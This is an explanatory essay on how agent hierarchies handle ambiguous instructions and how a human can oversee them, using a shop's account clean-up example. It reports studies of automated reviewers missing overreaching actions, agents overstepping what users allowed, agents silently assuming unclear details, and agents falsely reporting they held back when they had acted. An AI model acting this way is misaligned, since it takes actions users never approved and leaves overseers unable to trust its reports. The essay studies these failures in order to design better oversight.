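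The coordinator would need the same information in every version. If it could read the manager's earlier messages only when it was in charge, a better result might come from the messages rather than from moving the decision. The researchers could test the effect of the messages separately by comparing a coordinator that has read them with one that has only the words "clean up". This comparison would also provide measured figures for how often each tier is right, replacing the invented ones in the three-tier cost example.

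The researchers would also have to write down what the manager wants before the agents start. Some gaps should concern facts in the customer table and others her preferences. A few should be harmless, so that agents that ask about everything don't automatically score best. The researchers should measure how often the agents' choices match what she wanted, how often two sub-agents' choices conflict, how much harm wrong actions do, and how many questions reach her.

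A sub-agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity will behave the same way whether the rule is to decide or to escalate. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test in which one agent passes a user's ambiguous instruction to two others, and the researchers record whether those two ask for clarification. They exclude agents that received too little context to recognise the ambiguity. That is reasonable for measuring whether agents ask when they could, but a test of which tier should decide should include these cases, because a coordinator's rewording may have hidden the ambiguity. Pointing out the ambiguity to the sub-agent in some runs would separate failing to notice it from resolving it badly.

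The test would need roughly 1,500 jobs under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 55% to 60%, about the size of the gain in the booking experiment. Running the same jobs under every rule would reduce that number. Agachan and colleagues spent about $48 on 86 runs, and at that price 1,500 jobs under each of three rules would cost only about $2,500.

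## Can the principal still catch mistakes?

Any tier that resolves ambiguities will sometimes get them wrong, and the manager can correct only the mistakes she finds out about. If the removal sub-agent asks "archive or delete?", she learns that her instruction had two meanings while every account still exists. If it deletes the accounts and then reports that it took "clean up" to mean delete, she learns this too late to prevent the deletion. If it reports only that it has finished, she may not find out until a customer tells her.

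### How often agents show that they made a choice

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents given an unclear question ask the user, state an assumption and go on, or show no sign of noticing a gap. They took questions from three collections of research tasks and removed or blurred details such as the period, the population, the technical terms or the criteria for a good answer. Three agents that search the web and write long reports then answered the questions, without any warning that something might be missing. A language model sorted the runs by which of the three things the agent did.

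The table covers two of the collections, with all the removable details gone.

| Agent and collection | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| DR Tulu, ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| Tongyi, ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4, DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu, DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
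| Tongyi, DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

When only the scope of a ResearchQA question was missing, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 1.7% of runs. Two of the agents run on small models and GPT-5.4 has successors, so current agents may do better.

At GPT-5.4's rates in the first row, a manager whose agents met 1,000 ambiguities would hear about 181 before anyone acted, 76 afterwards, and the other 743 not at all. If a coordinator's summary kept only half of the stated assumptions, she would hear about 38 afterwards instead of 76.

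Silent assumptions are hard to catch because the finished work can look sound. On ResearchQA, the agents' scores fell by 60% to 65% when judged against what the full question required. Yet on the other two collections, the researchers checked citations for two of the agents and found no significant change in how often the sources supported the claims. One question was about using the inhaled drug tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about people who cough up blood. Checking its sources would not have exposed the problem, but anyone who knew the question was about tonsillectomy would have seen it.

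A stated assumption can still be wrong. Wen and colleagues compared four conditions, and in three of them, runs with a stated assumption lost more quality than runs in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. They suggest that agents may notice mainly the more serious ambiguities. If so, a manager with little time should check the flagged assumptions first, but she also has to check for unflagged ones, because they are far more numerous.

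The shop can't rely on a model's own account of whether it flags its assumptions. Song and colleagues asked models how they usually behave, and the answers matched the models' most common behaviour on only about half of the 23 habits in the study. Instructions changed some habits easily and others barely at all. A shop that tells its agents to report every assumption should therefore plant a few ambiguities in their tasks and check whether the agents report how they resolved them.

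### Errors that get past the coordinator

Suppose the lower tiers settle 1,000 ambiguities and get 80 wrong, and a coordinator reviews every decision and catches 70% of the errors. That leaves 24 errors uncaught.

That figure assumes the coordinator has the same chance of catching every error. A coordinator that runs on the same model as its sub-agents may share some of their misreadings. If it shares the misreadings behind half of the errors, it will approve those 40. It catches 28 of the other 40, so 52 errors remain, more than twice as many as before.

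Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives some evidence that a reviewer can misread an instruction in the same way as the agent it reviews. Anthropic tested auto mode's automated reviewer, itself a language model, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer let 17% of them through, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. But nine actions is a small sample, and Anthropic did not report whether a reviewer built on another company's model would have caught them.

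The manager could audit a random 10% of the choices herself. If 52 errors remain among the 1,000, she will find about five, provided she recognises every wrong choice she looks at. If the agents didn't record their choices, she has nothing to sample.

Correcting five errors hardly reduces the total, but she can also use the audit to estimate how common errors are. Five errors in a sample of 100 suggest a true rate between about 2% and 11%. One error can also lead her to others if the record shows which choices rest on the same reading. Suppose the 52 errors come from 13 misreadings, each applied four times. The audit has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of including at least one use of any given misreading, so it should expose four or five of them. She would fix about 18 errors by correcting every choice that relied on those.

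Adding a second coordinator would catch more errors, but it would also block more good choices. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of arranging people who judge projects imperfectly. In a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, while in a *polyarchy* one approval is enough. A hierarchy therefore accepts fewer bad projects than a polyarchy, but also fewer good ones.

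To apply this to the shop, suppose each coordinator also wrongly stops 10% of the 920 correct choices.

| Review | Wrong choices let through | Right choices stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0 |
| One coordinator | 24 | 92 |
| Two, and both must approve | 7 | 175 |
| Two, and both must approve, with the same blind spot on half the errors | 44 | 175 |
| Two, and either may approve | 41 | 9 |

If every stopped choice goes to the manager as a question, one coordinator generates 148 questions and stops 56 errors. If each question counts as a loss of 1, that coordinator is worth having when an error does more than about 2.6 units of harm. A second coordinator adds about 100 questions and stops only 17 more errors, so an error has to do about six units of harm to justify it. With the earlier harm figures of 4 for a wrong archive and 200 for a wrong deletion, the shop should review archiving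 once and deletion twice. If the coordinators share a blind spot, the second one stops only eight more errors, and the harm needed to justify it rises to about 11 units per error. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) weigh fewer errors against the cost of more evaluation to work out how many reviewers an organisation should have.

Anthropic's automated reviewer resembles a polyarchy, because an action needs only one approval. A quick filter checks every action, and a slower check reviews only those the filter would block. Adding the slower check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic split the review in two to save computing power, since careful reasoning keeps wrongful blocks rare but uses more of it than a quick yes or no.

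### When everything goes to the manager

Sending every ambiguity to the manager would let her see each one before anyone acted, but only if she read them properly. A manager's *span of control* is the number of people she can supervise effectively. Tomašev and colleagues argue that developers likewise need to know how many AI agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. That number depends on the task, since sensitive work needs closer attention than routine work.

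Suppose the manager has an hour a day for her agents and needs three minutes to think through each question, which lets her answer 20 a day. In the HiL-Bench tests, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 4.5 questions per database task, so four such tasks would take up most of her hour. With a fifth, she would have to spend less time on each question, let some agents wait, or start approving without thinking.

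Anthropic calls the last of these *approval fatigue*, when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to act. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

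Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have caught 89.6%, so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not harm anything they cared about, and people may be more careful with their own files. The result also doesn't show that a machine can replace the manager in judging what she meant, because "select accounts with no login for a year" looks harmless whether or not it matches her intent.

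Fatigue could severely weaken the manager's review in the earlier example. If she had to approve all 1,000 choices and caught errors at the testers' late rate of 5%, she would stop four of the 80 errors and let 76 through. If she read a random 100 choices carefully and caught 90% of the errors in them, she would stop about seven and let 73 through. If the agents sent her the 100 choices they were least sure about, and those contained half of the errors, she would stop 36 at the same 90% rate and let 44 through. How much selective escalation helps therefore depends on how well agents judge their own uncertainty, but even a random selection would do slightly better than asking her to approve everything.

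Experienced users seem to move away from approving each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users.

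Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the same figures show that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". These users may also be interrupting because they give the agent harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Still, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, so some users do catch misunderstandings during the work. That is much easier with one agent on the screen than with ten sub-agents whose work the user sees only through a coordinator's summary.

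### Who writes the question

Even a careful manager can approve a choice without noticing it. Suppose the coordinator asks, "May we remove the 4,000 inactive accounts?" She can agree without learning that the selection sub-agent used logins to decide which accounts were inactive. She would find out if the coordinator asked instead, "Of these customers, 1,200 have a standing order but never log in. Do they count as inactive?"

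Park applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to this problem. A system that proposes the options and describes the trade-offs can gain real authority over a decision, even if managers must still approve it. If the coordinator asks whether to delete the accounts now or after the audit, it has left out the option of archiving them. The manager could reject both options, but she would have to think of archiving herself.

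Agents often draw up the options that the user chooses from. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Clarifying a vague or incomplete request accounted for 13%. A list of options saves the user work and is often what she wants, but it is a worse way to ask about an ambiguity if all the options depend on the same reading of the request.

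Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action by claiming the user implicitly agreed to it. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and tool outputs, the reviewer did worse on the overreaching actions.

The manager can't work that way, because she needs the agent to tell her what it found. But the coordinator could pass on the sub-agent's question word for word, with the evidence first and any recommendation last. The shop could also have a second agent argue for a different reading. Park cites research on organisations finding that competition between advocates limits how selectively each can present information. This would work only if the second agent could think of a different reading, which is doubtful if both agents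 share a blind spot.

### Approved steps and the outcome they produce

The manager can also answer every question well and still get a result she never approved. On Monday she approves a list of customers who haven't logged in for a year. On Tuesday she agrees to archive their accounts. On Wednesday an agent asks whether it may delete archived data after a week instead of a year, and she agrees because it seems sensible before an audit. A week later, the shop has permanently erased the records of 1,200 paying customers.

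In the student essay *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) explains such cases as a mismatch of levels. People authorise a task, the software prompts them to confirm individual operations, and the harm comes from the outcome. A log could contain 47 approvals without showing what they were leading to.

A chain of agents can produce the same effect without asking anyone. An article published by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes an agent that is allowed to read a company's quarterly revenue figures. It passes them to a charting agent, which sends them to an outside service to draw the chart. Each agent stays within what it understands to be its task, but the figures have now left the company.

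One remedy is for the coordinator to tell the manager, before the first step, which customers would have no record a month later and ask whether she wanted that. People may scrutinise such proposals more than single operations. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to act. Some of that difference must arise because plans contain more to disagree with, and a user may reject a plan only to adjust a detail. A plan also describes what the agent intends to do, so the coordinator would need to go back to the manager if the sub-agents' discoveries changed the outcome.

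### Approval beforehand or audit afterwards

Approval beforehand prevents harm but makes agents wait. With an audit, they can keep working, but each mistake stays in place until someone finds it. The better choice depends on how quickly the harm builds up and whether the shop can undo it.

Suppose 8% of the agents' choices are wrong. If the manager approves each choice beforehand, the loss is 1 unit per choice. If she reviews them together once a week, the loss from reviewing is only 0.2 per choice, because no agent has to wait and she can read similar cases side by side. But with a weekly audit, a mistake stands for 3.5 days on average. If each mistake does 0.5 units of harm a day, the expected loss per choice is 0.2 + 0.08 × 3.5 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the audit is better. If it does 5 units a day, the loss is 1.6 and prior approval is better. The two are equal at about 2.9 units a day. This calculation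 assumes she finds every mistake and can reverse it, which she can't do if an agent has deleted accounts that had no backup.

In the clean-up, the checks might look like this.

| Choice | Can the shop undo it? | When the harm starts | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which accounts count as inactive | Yes, until an agent acts on the list | When removal starts | Review the list before removal |
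| Archiving accounts | Yes, while the archive exists | When a customer tries to log in | Audit before the archive expires |
| Deleting accounts | No | At once | Approval beforehand |
| Writing to customers | No | When customers read the letter | Approval of the draft |

Perhaps only a few actions need approval beforehand. In almost a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' systems, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a language model classified the calls one at a time, with little information about the surrounding system. It would probably count archiving as reversible even if the shop's software erased the archive a month later. Also, nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where changes are often easy to undo.

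The shop can make some irreversible work reversible by holding back the result until someone has reviewed it. Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, an opinion piece, recommends this approach for coding agents. Its author quickly got annoyed with approving one command after another and began giving Claude Code blanket permission for common ones. He prefers to let an agent work in a sealed environment and review the result before putting it into use. The shop's agents could run the whole clean-up on a copy of the customer table, and the manager could review the result once, checking which customers had been removed, before applying the changes to the real table. This doesn't help if she checks only the number of accounts removed, since 4,000 looks equally plausible under either reading of "inactive".

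Once the changes are live, someone has to look for mistakes. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, describe two ways the US Congress supervises government agencies. In *police-patrol* oversight, it examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In *fire-alarm* oversight, it sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, and looks into their complaints. They argue that Congress prefers fire alarms because they take less of its time and direct it to problems people care about.

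The manager's 10% audit is a police patrol, and the shop's complaints address is a fire alarm. The address takes almost none of her time until a complaint arrives, and a customer may notice a mistake that every agent missed. But an alarm depends on someone who is affected, notices and bothers to complain. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) describe fire alarms as pulled by groups dissatisfied with an agency's decisions, and dissatisfaction is different from error. Customers will complain about deletions that the manager wanted. If the sub-agent fails to remove an old account that it should have removed, nobody will complain, and only a patrol would find the mistake.

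Fire alarms usually come after the harm, but the shop can make them come earlier. If it archives the accounts, writes to the customers and deletes nothing for 60 days, a customer with a standing order has time to object. The alarm then works almost as well as prior approval, and the customers know whether they still use the shop. But they don't know whether the manager wants to keep them as customers, so she still has to decide what to do with the replies.

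### What a record of delegated choices must contain

Audits and complaints are of little use if nobody can trace a result back to the choice that produced it. The O'Reilly article argues that companies should be able to reconstruct who delegated what, under which constraints, and what evidence each agent produced when it finished. In many current systems, logs record that one program called another but not whether anyone authorised the request. The article's author is developing a protocol that attaches an agent's identity, permissions and delegation history to each request, and acknowledges that the work is at an early stage.

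Such a protocol could prove that the removal sub-agent had permission to delete accounts, but the record would need further entries to show that the sub-agent had to decide what "clean up" meant.

| Entry | Example from the shop |
|---|---|
| The principal's exact words | "Clean up inactive customer accounts before the audit" |
| The words each agent received, and from whom | The coordinator wrote, "Clean up the accounts on this list" |
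| The readings the agent considered | Archive or delete |
| The choice, and which agent made it | Archive, chosen by the removal sub-agent |
| The reason for the choice | The retention policy doesn't cover the case, and archiving is reversible |
| Everything that depends on the choice | 4,000 accounts and the letters to their owners |
| The last date for undoing it | 60 days after archiving |
| Who confirmed it, and what they saw | Nobody yet |

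The second entry matters because, as Anthropic points out, the coordinator's instruction takes the place of the user's message inside a sub-agent, so every task looks as though the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks a task when the coordinator hands it over, while the reviewer can still see that an agent chose it. It checks again when the sub-agent returns its results, but then it only adds a warning.

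The last entry protects the manager from being blamed for something she never saw. If the record contains only "approved", nobody can tell whether she approved deleting paying customers' accounts or a request to remove inactive ones. The record should keep the question as she received it, including the options.

Software should write as much of the record as possible, because Liu and colleagues found that agents sometimes report that they held back when they had acted. The record should also be stored outside the agents' memory. Huang mentions a user who told an agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval before acting, but the agent's memory system lost the instruction. A program can log the instructions, actions and times, but only the agent can supply its reasons and the interpretations it considered. An auditor should treat those as claims to check.

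An agent can't record a choice it didn't notice. In the study by Wen and colleagues, such runs were usually the majority, and their entries for readings and reasons would be blank. But an auditor could find some of these choices by comparing what an agent received with what it did. If the selection sub-agent received the word "inactive" and searched for customers whose last login was more than a year ago, it turned a vague word into an exact condition, whether or not it noticed. Another agent could search the logs for such places and list them for the manager, who could quickly see that the search had used logins when she meant purchases.
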